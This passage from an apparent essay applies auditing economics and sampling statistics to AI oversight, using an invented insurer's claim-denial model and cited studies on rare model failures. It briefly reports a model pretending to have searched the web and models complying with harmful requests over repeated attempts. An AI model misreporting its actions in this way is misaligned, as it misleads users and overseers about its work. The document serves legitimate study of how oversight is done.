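| $8 million | 25% | 20% |
| $4 million | 50% | 33% |
| $2 million | 100% | 50% |
| $1 million | No probability is high enough | 67% |

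Recovering the gain from a false report matters more than the fine when the fine is small, and makes little difference when the fine is large. If the insurer keeps the $2 million it gained by lying and pays a $1 million fine, it profits even when an inspection is certain. A regulator with weak fines should therefore first seek the power to make the developer repay what it gained.

A fine capped at a fixed sum also deters the biggest lies least. If a developer caught lying must repay the gain and pay an $8 million fine, the inspection probability must be at least 20% to deter a lie that gains $2 million, but 67% to deter one that gains $16 million. If the fine is instead *n* times the gain, on top of repayment, the minimum probability is 1/(1 + *n*) however large the gain.

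Both kinds of penalty are in use. Das and colleagues mention that China's export control authority fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover. If the turnover is the gain and the exporter keeps it, the minimum chance of inspection is between 10% and 20%. Virginia charges toll evaders the toll plus a fee of up to $100. At the maximum fee, catching about one in 20 evaders would be enough to deter evasion of a $5 toll.

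By this formula, almost everyone should have cheated on American income tax. In *A Model of Tax Compliance with Budget-Constrained Auditors*, Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1984) calculated that if the fine was between half of the evaded tax and all of it, the tax authority would need to be able to audit between 50% and 67% of taxpayers to deter cheating. It audited about 2%, yet estimates at the time put unreported income at only 10 to 15% of taxable income. In their 1986 paper, Graetz and colleagues allow for "habitual compliers", who report truthfully even when lying would save them money, either from conviction or because they are wage earners with little opportunity to cheat.

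The formula therefore gives the inspection probability that would deter someone who lies whenever they expect to gain from it. An auditor may reasonably plan for such a developer, but the formula doesn't predict how many people will lie, so the auditor shouldn't conclude that every developer inspected less often is lying.

### Leaving a margin above the minimum

At exactly the minimum inspection probability, a false report and an honest one are worth the same to the developer. Economists often assume that indifferent people tell the truth, as Townsend does in his analysis of random audits. Das and colleagues assume the opposite. When there are several equilibria, meaning patterns of reporting in which nobody gains by changing their own report, the agents in their model settle on the one that is worst for the auditor.

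Their two-type example shows how much depends on this assumption. Half of the agents are low types and half are high types, which might represent low and high need. The agency pays 1 to anyone who reports low and 2 to anyone who reports high. It audits each high report with probability *p*, at a cost of 1 per audit, and collects a penalty of 4 if the audit finds a low type. A low type receives 1 for reporting truthfully and 2 − 4*p* on average for lying, so the two payoffs are equal when *p* is 1/4.

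The agency values an honest low report at 3, an honest high report at 4 and a false high report at 0, before payments, penalties and audit costs. Net of these, its average value per agent at audit probability *p* is (4 − *p*)/2 if everyone is honest, but only *p* if all the low types lie. When *p* is exactly 1/4, in the worst case they all lie and the agency gets 1/4. Just above 1/4, low types do better by reporting honestly, and the agency's value jumps to nearly 15/8.

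| Audit probability | What the low types do | Agency's value per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Lie | 0.20 |
| 25% | Indifferent, so in the worst case they lie | 0.25 |
| 26% | Tell the truth | 1.87 |
| 33.3% | Tell the truth | 1.83 |

No audit probability is best, because the agency can always gain a little by moving closer to 1/4 from above. In practice, the exact choice matters little as long as it stays above 1/4. The agency loses about 0.04 per agent if it audits a third of high reports instead of just over a quarter, but it risks losing more than 1.6 if it audits exactly a quarter.

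An AI auditor should therefore allow for errors in its estimates of *g* and *F* by using the highest gain and the lowest fine that it finds plausible. It might believe that the insurer gains $2 million from a false report and would be fined $8 million, and set the inspection probability at 21%, just above the 20% minimum. If the gain is really $3 million and the insurer's lawyers get the fine reduced to $6 million, the minimum is 3/9, or 33%, and the insurer will file a false report.

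The drop in the example is sudden because all the low types have the same gain and face the same penalty. Developers with different amounts to hide would start lying at different inspection probabilities, so a small shortfall would tempt only some of them. A regulator supervising a single large developer doesn't have this protection.

### Many developers and one budget

So far the auditor could choose *p* directly. A regulator with a fixed number of inspections chooses it only indirectly, because *p* also depends on how many reports look suspicious. Suppose the regulator supervises 100 insurers. Thirty of them would each gain $2 million by concealing wrongful denials, and the other 70 have nothing to hide. An insurer caught filing a false report loses that gain and also pays $8 million, so each clean report needs a 20% chance of inspection.

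If all the insurers are honest, the regulator receives 70 clean reports, and 14 inspections are enough because they cover 20% of those reports. But if the other 30 insurers send clean reports too, 14 inspections cover only 14% of the 100, and each of the 30 gains by lying. With 18 inspections, either outcome can persist, because the regulator inspects 26% of clean reports if every insurer is honest but only 18% if all 30 lie. The regulator needs more than 20 inspections to rule out the outcome in which all 30 lie.

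Graetz and colleagues (1984) call this a "congestion" effect. When taxpayers share a limited number of audits, each taxpayer who cheats makes cheating safer for the others. Their model has the same two limits. Below the lower limit, everyone with something to hide lies, whatever the tax authority does. Between the two limits, several outcomes are possible, and the one where everyone with something to hide lies costs taxpayers the least. In the full version of their paper, Das and colleagues prove a similar result for an agency that can commit to an audit rule. If the agency's budget is at or below the upper limit, it is an equilibrium for everyone to report the most profitable type, whichever rule the agency announces.

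The regulator therefore needs a budget large enough for the number of clean reports it would receive if everyone lied, although it will use fewer inspections if everyone is honest. Legislatures don't always provide that much. Graetz and colleagues cite a programme that matched tax returns against other records and found 9.4 million cases of under-reporting in 1979. The tax authority investigated only 3.6 million of them, even though the investigations brought in ten times what they cost. In *Efficient Committed Budget for Implementing Target Audit Probability for Many Inspectees*, Yim (2009) looks for the smallest budget an authority must set aside in advance to reach a chosen audit probability.

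### When the regulator cannot bind itself

Even a regulator with a large enough budget may be unable to commit to inspecting. Suppose the regulator of the 100 insurers promises to inspect 21% of clean reports, and all 30 insurers with problems admit them. If an inspection costs $1 million, the regulator spends about $15 million checking 15 of the 70 clean reports and finds no false ones. It is then tempted to stop inspecting, like the lender whose borrowers all tell the truth.

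In their 1986 paper, Graetz and colleagues use the term "empty threats" for promises that the tax authority would not want to keep, and work out what happens if nobody believes them. In their model, a taxpayer with either a high or a low income files a report, and the authority then decides whether it expects to collect enough to justify the cost of an audit.

The insurers can take the taxpayers' place. Let *q* be the share of insurers with something to hide and *α* the share of those that lie. By Bayes's rule, the share of clean reports that are false is

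*μ* = *qα* / (*qα* + 1 − *q*)

An inspection that exposes a false report brings in *g* + *F*, or $10 million, if the regulator counts the money that goes back to patients. With an inspection cost *c* of $1 million, inspecting pays only if more than 10% of clean reports are false. If fewer are false, the regulator stops inspecting and more insurers lie. If more are false, it inspects every clean report and the insurers stop lying. The only stable point is the one at which inspections just break even. Setting *μ* equal to *c*/(*g* + *F*) and solving for *α* gives

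*α* = (1 − *q*)*c* / [*q*(*g* + *F* − *c*)]

With *q* at 30%, this is 0.7/2.7, so about 26% of insurers with something to hide will lie. Those insurers must also be indifferent between lying and honesty, which requires an inspection probability of *g*/(*g* + *F*), the same 20% as before. The regulator inspects about as often as one that keeps its promises, but still gets some false reports.

| Average outcome among 100 insurers | Regulator bound to inspect 21% of clean reports | Regulator that decides after seeing the reports |
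|---|---|---|
| False reports | 0 | 7.8 |
| Inspections | 14.7 | 15.6 |
| False reports exposed | 0 | 1.6 |
| False reports never exposed | 0 | 6.2 |

Khalil found that an authority that cannot commit to an audit policy audits more often, but in that setting the authority also chooses the terms of the contract. Here the legislature has already fixed the fine, so the lack of commitment leads to more lying instead.

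The regulator that decides afterwards at least recovers what it spends, since 1.6 exposed reports bring in as much as 15.6 inspections cost, whereas the bound regulator collects nothing. Graetz and colleagues (1984) similarly note that a tax authority with enough auditors could get full compliance by auditing slightly more often than the threshold, at trivial extra cost, but would lose its income from fines. A regulator that is funded by fines, or has to justify its budget by the number of violations it finds, therefore has a reason to tolerate some dishonesty.

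In the model, cheaper inspections lead fewer insurers to lie but don't increase the share of clean reports that the regulator inspects. At $100,000 per inspection, only 2.4% of insurers with something to hide would lie, because inspecting would be worthwhile even if very few reports were false. A higher fine reduces both lying and inspections. If inspections cost too much to be worthwhile even when every insurer with something to hide lies, the regulator never inspects and all of those insurers lie.

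Having some habitually honest companies also doesn't reduce the number of false reports at first. If half of the 30 insurers always told the truth, the other half would lie twice as often, and there would still be about eight false reports. The number would start to fall only once about three-quarters of the insurers were habitually honest, because by then all the rest would be lying.

These results depend on what the regulator wants. Graetz and colleagues assume that the tax authority maximizes revenue after audit costs, and they acknowledge that any such assumption is controversial. An AI regulator would presumably also care about the patients. If it valued exposing each false report at $20 million instead of $10 million, inspections would be worth their cost once 5% of clean reports were false, and the share of insurers lying would fall from 26% to 12%. Some insurers would still lie as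 long as the regulator inspected only when it expected to find enough false reports to justify the cost.

One remedy is to give the decision to someone who has no reason to reconsider it. In *Delegation as Commitment* (1989), a government that can't commit itself to an audit policy does as well as one that can, by putting a manager in charge of the policy and paying the manager according to publicly observable totals. An AI regulator might try something similar by hiring an audit firm under a contract that fixes how many clean reports the firm must inspect, whatever the inspections find.

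## How many cases must be read to find a rare failure

To check a report about the model's failures, the auditor has to reread some of the model's decisions. If the model seldom fails, a small sample may contain no errors even when the report is false.

Suppose the model gets a share *e* of its decisions in a category wrong, and the auditor picks *n* of them at random. Each is correct with probability 1 − *e*, so all of them are correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The auditor therefore sees at least one failure with probability

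1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

The invented insurer's model gets 5% of its unusual denials wrong. An auditor who reviews ten of these denials has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of finding at least one error, and would need to review 59 to raise that chance to 95%.

| Error rate | Reviews for a 20% chance of finding an error | Reviews for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 59 |
| 2% | 12 | 149 |
| 1% | 23 | 299 |
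| 0.1% | 224 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 2,232 | 29,956 |

A failure that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many reviews to find. The total number of cases in the category hardly affects how many reviews are needed, unless the auditor reads a large share of them.

The auditor can use the same formula to interpret a sample with no failures. Setting (1 − *e*)ⁿ equal to 5% and solving for *e* gives about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 500 reviews without an error, the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/500, or 0.6%. After ten such reviews, the limit is about 26% (the rule gives 30%, which is a little too high for such a small sample). The limit applies only to the cases the auditor sampled from, so 500 correct approvals are no evidence about the error rate among denials.

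An auditor may need to see a failure more than once to recognise a pattern. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 ChatGPT responses. They assumed that their search would catch any kind that occurred at least ten times, allowed for up to ten new kinds, and accepted a 5% chance of missing one. Under these assumptions, they could rule out only new kinds that occurred in at least 0.00286% of responses, or about 20 times on average in a sample of that size. By the rule of three, a kind recognisable from one example would need to occur only about three times on average.

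### Deterring a lie and measuring a rate

Suppose the insurer reports that it never wrongly denies an unusual claim. A single confirmed error proves the report false, so the chance of finding one has to reach the minimum inspection probability. With an $8 million fine and repayment of the gain, that minimum was 20%. Five reviews are enough, because they have a 23% chance of finding at least one error. If the law caps the fine at $2 million, the minimum rises to 50% and the auditor needs 14 reviews. With a $1 million cap, the minimum is 67% and the auditor needs 22 reviews.

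An auditor needs fewer reviews if it reads a few cases every year than if it reads many in some years and none in others. If it read 59 cases with a probability of 21% each year, it would catch the lie about as often as the honesty constraint requires, but it would average 12 reviews a year instead of five. The first few reviews add the most to the chance of catching a lie, because a later review matters only if all the earlier ones found nothing.

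These numbers depend on an error rate that the auditor doesn't know, so the auditor should plan for the lowest rate at which lying would still be worthwhile for the insurer. The numbers are also correct only if every review reaches the right verdict.

Five reviews are nearly useless for measuring the error rate. They will usually contain no errors or one, which would suggest a rate of 0% or 20%. Even 59 reviews with three errors are consistent with any rate from about 1% to 14%. The standard error of a measured rate, its typical distance from the truth, is

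√(*e*(1 − *e*)/*n*)

To measure a 5% rate to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about 460 reviews, or 370 if it accounts for the fact that there are only 2,000 unusual denials. That would take most of its annual budget.

### When the developer claims a low rate

An insurer can make its report harder to refute by admitting to a few errors. If it claims an error rate of 1%, finding one error in 59 cases doesn't refute the claim, because a sample of that size would contain at least one error 45% of the time even if the claim were true. The auditor has to find enough errors to show that the true rate is higher.

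The next table assumes that the true rate is 5%. The auditor wants a 95% chance of rejecting the insurer's claim in that case, but no more than a 5% chance of rejecting the claim if it is true.

| Insurer's claim | Reviews needed | Errors needed to reject the claim |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 59 | 1 |
| At most 1% | 181 | 5 |
| At most 2% | 386 | 13 |

For a claim of 3%, the auditor would need roughly 1,000 reviews.

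Deterrence also requires more reviews, though the number rises less steeply. An auditor who still read five cases and rejected the 1% claim after a single error would punish an honest insurer about 5% of the time. If the regulator allows only a 2% chance of that mistake, the auditor must read 17 cases and reject the claim only after finding at least two errors. A regulator might therefore ask the insurer for a list of the errors it has found as well as a rate, because it is easier to prove that the list omits a serious error than that the rate is false.

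The conclusion drawn from a small sample also depends on who has the burden of proof. In *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, with the legal presumption as the null hypothesis. If the law presumes that the developer complies, the auditor has to gather enough evidence to show otherwise, whereas a presumption of noncompliance gives the developer a reason to supply evidence.

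Suppose the auditor finds no errors in 20 unusual denials. Under a presumption of compliance, the claim of a 1% error rate stands, although a model with a 5% error rate would pass the same test 36% of the time. Under a presumption of non-compliance, the insurer would need 299 reviews without an error to show that its rate is below 1%. Even a model with a true rate of 0.5% would pass that test only 22% of the time, so the insurer would need a larger sample that allows for a few errors.

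### Sampling some categories more heavily

An auditor who suspects errors among denials will want to review more denials than a simple random sample would contain. The auditor can still estimate the overall error rate by sampling at random within each category and weighting each category's error rate by its share of all cases. In this invented sample, the auditor happens to find errors at exactly the true rates.

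| Category | Decisions | Reviews | Errors found | Estimated errors in the category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 70,000 | 100 | 2 | 1,400 |
| Routine denials | 20,000 | 100 | 2 | 400 |
| Denials of complex claims | 8,000 | 200 | 8 | 320 |
| Denials of unusual claims | 2,000 | 100 | 5 | 100 |
| Total | 100,000 | 500 | 17 | 2,220 |

The auditor found 17 errors in 500 reviews, or 3.4%, but the model's error rate is 2.2%. The weighted estimate corrects for this by counting each reviewed approval as 700 decisions and each reviewed complex denial as 40. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* that such an estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over repeated samples, however the auditor divides its reviews among the categories, as long as each category gets at least one. An auditor who skips approvals can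 estimate the error rate for denials but not for the whole model.

Uneven sampling makes the overall estimate less precise. In the example, the 95% margin of error is 2.0 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for a simple random sample of 500, because only 100 reviews represent the 70,000 approvals.

An auditor who wants the most precise estimate of the overall error rate should use Neyman allocation. *TS-Neyman* (2026) explains that this rule assigns reviews to each category in proportion to *N* × *S*, where *N* is the size of the category and *S* is the standard deviation within it. For an error rate *e*, *S* is √(*e*(1 − *e*)). A category with no errors needs few reviews because every case is the same, while one where the model is right half the time needs many.

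For the insurer, *S* is 0.14 for approvals and routine denials, 0.20 for complex denials and 0.22 for unusual ones. Neyman allocation divides the 500 reviews into 335 approvals, 96 routine denials, 54 complex denials and 15 unusual ones. Sampling in proportion to size would give 350, 100, 40 and 10. The two allocations are so similar that Neyman's reduces the variance of the estimate by less than 2%.

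It saves more when the categories differ more. Liu and colleagues tested a version of it on four benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Because an auditor doesn't know *S* beforehand, they had a smaller, cheaper model answer each question ten times and used its disagreements with itself as a guide. Their method needed 15% to 28% fewer expert labels than plain random sampling for the same precision. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it needed 22 labels instead of 30. They used only questions with answers a program could check, so the savings may be smaller where experts disagree. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates a saving of up to 12.9% in human reviews when an automatic judge is much more reliable in one category than in another.

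Neyman allocation is the wrong rule for an auditor who mainly wants to catch wrongful denials, since it assigns two-thirds of the budget to approvals. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) finds a similar conflict between measuring and deciding, in which Neyman allocation can neglect the prompts that most limit how fast evidence for a decision builds up.

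### Why a targeted search gives no overall rate

Weighting works because the auditor knows how likely it was to pick each case. An auditor that follows up complaints, or searches for denials that look wrong, doesn't know these probabilities. Suppose it reads 50 unusual denials that patients complained about and finds 40 errors. It then knows that at least 40 of the 2,000 unusual denials, or 2%, were wrong, but it can't infer that the error rate for all of them is 80%. To estimate the rest, it can treat the 50 complaints as a separate category and draw a random sample from the other 1,950.

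OpenAI tests new models on "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI compare the rates of misbehavior on these prompts with the rates in ordinary use, and their figures show that the two can be far apart.

| Behaviour of GPT-5.4 | Rate on challenging prompts | Rate in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% |
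| Violence | 16.9% | 0.014% |
| Hate | 5.7% | 0.039% |
| Extremism | 0% | 0.005% |

No single correction factor would turn one column into the other. The rate on challenging prompts is about 330 times too high for harassment and 1,200 times too high for violence, yet these prompts miss extremism entirely. They were also poor at predicting whether a new model would be better or worse than the last. Among behaviours whose rate in use changed by at least half, they predicted the direction correctly in 7 of 13 cases, while rerunning a random sample of past conversations with the new model did so in 12.

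### Checking a model's confidence

Calibration error, the subject of *The Verification Tax*, is harder to check than an error rate. It is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. If a model is 90% confident in a group of answers and gets 80% of them right, the gap for that group is ten points. The auditor has to estimate the gap at every level of confidence, so each estimate uses only part of the sample.

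The paper's main theorems describe how quickly the best possible estimate improves. Let *m* be the number of labelled cases and *L* a limit on how sharply the gap can change as confidence changes. If the auditor takes cases as they come, the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to

(*Le*/*m*)^(1/3)

If it can choose cases by the model's confidence, the error shrinks in proportion to

(*e*/*m*)^(1/2)

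With an error rate of 5%, 500 cases and *L* equal to 1, the estimation error is 4.6 percentage points in the passive version and 1.0 in the active one, ignoring constant factors. Halving the estimation error takes eight times as many cases in the passive version and four times as many in the active one. The paper also finds that when *m* × *e*, the number of errors the auditor expects to see, is below about 1, no method can detect a calibration gap as large as the error rate.

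The cube-root formula doesn't apply when an auditor only wants to know how often the insurer's model is wrong. A plain random sample measures that error rate with a standard error of about (*e*/*m*)^(1/2).

The theorems come from one independent author, Jason Wang, and assume that the calibration gap changes smoothly with confidence. His lower and upper limits for the passive version differ by a logarithmic factor. The paper's figure of 1.25 million labelled cases for a medical imaging model looks too high. It is the sum of ten samples of 125,000, one for each demographic group. But a single random sample of 125,000 would contain 6,250 patients from the smallest group, which is the number the formula requires, and at least as many from every other group. The 700,000 or so existing cases may therefore be enough.

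### Estimating rare behaviour in language models

Language models answer billions of messages a day, so even very rare failures occur regularly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers harmful outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, for which plain sampling would take too much computing. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion takes three billion clean responses. Researchers have found methods that need far fewer, partly because they can run the model repeatedly and have a program judge each response.

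Testing each prompt once can greatly understate how many prompts can cause a failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, answered each request once, it complied with 1.6% of them. Over 10,000 attempts per request, it complied at least once with 74%.

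To estimate such probabilities from fewer attempts, Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activations to make it less safe. They sample from the altered model and weight each harmful response by the original model's probability of producing it divided by the altered model's. A harmful response that is 1,000 times more likely to come from the altered model counts as a thousandth of a response. This is the same correction as in sampling by category, applied to single responses. The method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. But it requires access to the model's internals, which an outside auditor may not have.

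*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that leaves the model unchanged. It pauses the model several times while it writes, copies the unfinished responses that seem likely to turn harmful, and drops some of the others. The copies share the weight of the original, which keeps the estimate unbiased. One test estimated how often a small model's continuation of a children's story was toxic. A plain sample of about a million stories put the probability at 1.24 in 100,000. With 14,336 samples, the best version of the new method gave an average of 1.29 in 100,000 over 40 runs and was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. But the spread between runs was larger than the estimate, so an auditor couldn't rely on a single run. A version that used only the toxicity score to choose which responses to copy did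 worse than plain sampling. Weighted ensemble sampling also reads the model's internals.

An auditor who can see only prompts and responses could use RareTrap, which Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) present in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. It estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. If a tenth of responses exceed some length, a tenth of those exceed a greater length, and a tenth of those exceed the limit that matters, the probability of exceeding the limit is one in 1,000. At each stage, the method generates new prompts similar to those that produced the most extreme responses. It needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long output. The prompts come from a mathematical construction, so its estimates apply to that set of prompts and not to what users type. The method also requires a failure that comes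 in degrees, and a wrongly denied claim has no series of milder failures leading up to it.

Another approach is to extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each of 100 to 1,000 test prompts produces a harmful response, even if none has done so yet. They apply a logarithmic transformation, fit a line to the ten highest values, and extend it to predict the probability for the most dangerous prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The forecasts assume that later prompts resemble the test prompts, which may not hold if users adapt their attacks to the model.

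Williams and colleagues avoid artificial prompts by taking about 1.3 million real conversations across four releases and having the new model write the next reply. Their predicted failure rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched. This occurred in 35 of every 100,000 replies, 21 times the predicted rate of 1.7. An outside auditor without access to private conversations could use the public collection WildChat, though predictions from it were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own data.

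Even a simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions of the simulation sample more heavily where misbehaviour is likely and then correct for the resulting bias.

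## Dividing a fixed number of inspections among kinds of failure

An auditor who pays for each inspection can judge each one separately and inspect whenever the expected benefit exceeds the price. If the auditor instead has 500 reviews for the year, it has to weigh possible reviews against each other, because reading one more routine denial leaves one fewer review for complex denials, even though it adds nothing to wages.

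### A regulator that can make only so many checks

*Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) models a regulator that can verify up to a fixed number of parties for free, and no more. In the main example, the regulator hands out free carbon permits. Every firm wants as many as it can get, but the regulator wants to give each firm the number that suits its cost of cutting emissions, which only the firm knows. The regulator can't impose fines, so the harshest penalty for lying is to get no permits.

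The best scheme has a cut-off. A firm that reports a need below the cut-off receives a basic allowance equal to the cut-off and never faces an audit. The regulator randomly selects which firms to audit from those that ask for more, and a larger request makes an audit more likely. After an audit, an honest firm receives exactly what it asked for and a liar receives nothing. A firm that asks for more but isn't audited generally receives less than it requested.

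Brzustowski and Erlanson solve a case with two firms and one audit, where each firm's true need is equally likely to be anywhere in a range. If the range is 0 to 100 permits, the cut-off is about 16. The other figures below follow from their formulas.

| Request | Chance of an audit | Permits after an audit, if honest | Permits without an audit | Average permits for a firm that makes this request falsely |
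|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | – | 16 | 16 |
| 30 | 30% | 30 | 23 | 16 |
| 50 | 59% | 50 | 39 | 16 |
| 80 | 77% | 80 | 69 | 16 |

The last column is the same in every row because the best scheme leaves a firm indifferent among all lies. If a firm expected fewer permits from one lie than from the others, the regulator would be doing more than necessary to deter that lie. It could audit that request less often and use the spare audits on other requests, or give unaudited firms more of what they asked for. Honesty can still be strictly better than any lie. A firm that needs 50 permits expects about 45 if it says so, compared with 16 if it lies.

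The fixed capacity matters most for modest requests. With two firms, the regulator audits a request between about 20 and 36 only when the other firm asks for less. If the numbers of firms and audits grow in proportion, the regulator can predict how many large requests it will receive, and the cap works exactly like a constant price per audit. The smaller requests above the basic allowance are then no longer candidates for an audit. Sharing capacity also helps. When the firms are alike, a regulator with ten audits for 20 firms does at least as well per firm as one with a single audit for two. A government that gave each regional office its own small team of AI experts would lose some of this benefit.

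For an AI regulator, the allowance could be the number of denials that an insurer may issue without a human signature. Insurers that accepted a low standard number would face no audit, and those that claimed high reliability and wanted more would enter the audit pool. This is an inference from the permit model, in which each firm has a single number to report and an audit reveals it perfectly.

Random selection isn't always necessary. In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) consider someone who has a single grant to give away and bears a cost for each check. Under the best rule, the giver chooses a favoured candidate and a threshold. If no other candidate's reported value, minus the cost of checking that candidate, exceeds the threshold, the favoured candidate gets the grant without a check. Otherwise the giver checks the candidate with the highest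 report net of that cost, and awards the grant if the report is true. A lie can win the grant only by becoming the highest net report, which the giver always checks. In the permit problem, several firms can gain from lying at once and the regulator can't check them all, so it has to choose among them at random.

The favoured candidate tends to be one who is expensive to check. Suppose two hospitals apply for the grant, the value of funding each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and checking costs 8 for hospital A and 2 for hospital B. The rule favours A, and the giver checks no one unless B claims a value above 34.

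That is sensible for someone trying to save on checks, but an AI auditor who reasoned the same way would neglect complex denials, which take the longest to review and which the insurer has little reason to correct. Ben-Porath and colleagues treat the cost of a check as fixed, and find that a candidate always does at least as well when favoured. A developer that could raise that cost would therefore have a reason to keep records that are slow to read.

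### One developer with several failures to hide

Each firm in these models has one fact to hide, but a developer may have many. Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, ask how much an investigator can learn from someone who knows several facts when the investigator can verify only one. They find that the investigator can often learn all of them.

In their example, a company is hiring a programmer and has time to test either maths or coding. The candidate wants the company to think the sum of his two skills is as high as possible. If the company announces a maths test, it learns nothing about his coding. If it lets him choose, he picks his stronger skill, and the company learns nothing about the other except that it is weaker.

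The company does better by asking for the ratio of the two skills and using the answer to set the odds of each test. Suppose the candidate scores 60 in maths and 20 in coding. He reports three to one, so the company tests maths with a probability of 75% and coding with 25%. It then works out the untested skill from the ratio. If he falsely reports one to one, each test is equally likely. The company will believe his total is 120 if it tests maths and 40 if it tests coding. The average is 80, the same as his true total, so he gains nothing on average by lying. The company also has no reason to skip the test, because the ratio alone doesn't reveal how good he is.

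Whether this works depends on how the rewards for different facts combine. Suppose a regulator decides how much to relax its supervision of the insurer based on which denials the model handles reliably, but can examine only one category thoroughly. The model may be unreliable on complex denials, unusual denials, or both. An insurer caught making a false claim about the model's reliability loses the whole reward. The table shows three invented reward schedules, in millions of dollars a year.

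| How the rewards combine | Reliable on complex denials only | Reliable on unusual denials only | Reliable on both | Minimum chance of checking complex denials | Minimum chance of checking unusual denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They add up | 6 | 2 | 8 | 75% | 25% |
| Each is worth less alongside the other | 7 | 5 | 8 | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Each is worth more alongside the other | 1 | 1 | 8 | 87.5% | 87.5% |

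Under the schedule in which the rewards add up, suppose an insurer's model fails on complex denials, but the insurer claims it is reliable on both complex and unusual ones. The insurer collects $8 million unless the regulator checks complex denials, whereas it would collect $2 million by reporting honestly. To deter the false claim, the chance *p* of that check must satisfy (1 − *p*) × 8 ≤ 2, so *p* must be at least 75%. The same calculation gives a minimum of 25% for unusual denials, so the regulator has just enough capacity. It has no margin for error, because raising one probability means lowering the other.

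A reward is *submodular* if success in one category is worth less when the insurer also succeeds in the other. The two minimum probabilities then add up to less than 100%, so a single check can deter both lies with some probability left over. The reward is *supermodular* if each success is worth more alongside the other. The minimum probabilities in the example then add up to 175%, so a single check can't deter both lies. Carroll and Egorov prove that an investigator can learn everything under any submodular reward, however many facts there are, but can't when the reward is strictly supermodular. With only two facts, the investigator can learn everything exactly when the reward for both is no greater than the sum of the rewards for each alone.

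A licence that requires a model to pass in every category is an extreme supermodular reward. A regulator with few inspections should therefore give credit for each category separately where it can. Fines can also help, although Carroll and Egorov's model has none. In the bottom row of the table, a fine of $6 million on top of the lost reward would reduce each minimum to 7/14, or 50%, so one random check would again be enough.

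In this theory, one check reveals everything about a category, but measuring the error rate on unusual denials alone would take about 370 of the auditor's 500 reviews. If the insurer claims that its error rates are low, small samples will seldom disprove it. The auditor could instead choose one category at random each year and review enough cases to measure its error rate.

Asking the developer where to look would be easier still. Ball and Gao (2025), in *Checking Cheap Talk*, revised in 2026, study a buyer who can check one attribute of a product and has not committed to any rule. The seller names the product's best few attributes without ranking them. The buyer checks one at random and buys if it is good. He has some reason to follow the advice, because if the best attribute is bad, all the others must be too.

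The advice mostly benefits the seller. In Ball and Gao's example, a product has four attributes, and the number of good ones is equally likely to be anything from zero to four. The chance of a sale is 50% if the buyer checks an attribute at random and 80% if he checks the one the seller names as best. At the highest price at which the buyer will still follow the advice, he is no better off than with a random check. He gains something at lower prices. Ball and Gao find similar outcomes when the buyer can check several attributes.

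An insurer that steered its auditor towards routine denials could pass in the same way. The auditor would learn that the model doesn't fail everywhere but would miss that it gets 5% of unusual denials wrong. Carroll and Egorov's candidate also influences which test he takes, but by making a claim about all his skills, which either test can contradict.

### Three ways to spend 500 reviews

None of these theorems determines how to divide 500 expert reviews among the insurer's four categories. The auditor could sample in proportion to each category's size, or use Neyman's formula, which gives the most precise estimate of the overall error rate. It could also combine a minimum number of random inspections with targeted ones. In the version compared below, it draws 50 cases at random from all 100,000 decisions and divides the other 450 among the three kinds of denial by Neyman's formula. The targeted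 reviews go to denials because an auditor learns most where the developer's interests differ from the public's, as Blattner and colleagues argued about summaries of models.

| | Proportional | Neyman | Random floor and targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 350 | 335 | 35 |
| Routine denials | 100 | 96 | 272 |
| Denials of complex claims | 40 | 54 | 151 |
| Denials of unusual claims | 10 | 15 | 42 |
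| Chance of finding a wrongful denial of an unusual claim | 40% | 54% | 88% |
| Wrongful denials found, on average | 4.1 | 4.8 | 13.6 |
| Wrongful approvals found, on average | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.7 |

In six years out of ten, proportional sampling finds none of the wrongful denials of unusual claims. Most of the errors it does find are wrongful approvals, which the insurer already wants to fix. Neyman's formula does only slightly better.

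The targeted plan finds about three times as many wrongful denials, but it provides little information about approvals. If all 35 of the approvals it reviews were correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 8%, or about 5,700 approvals a year. The estimate of the overall error rate also becomes too imprecise to use, with a margin of error of about 3.3 percentage points instead of 1.3. For denials alone, the margin is 1.5 points, compared with 2.6 under proportional sampling.

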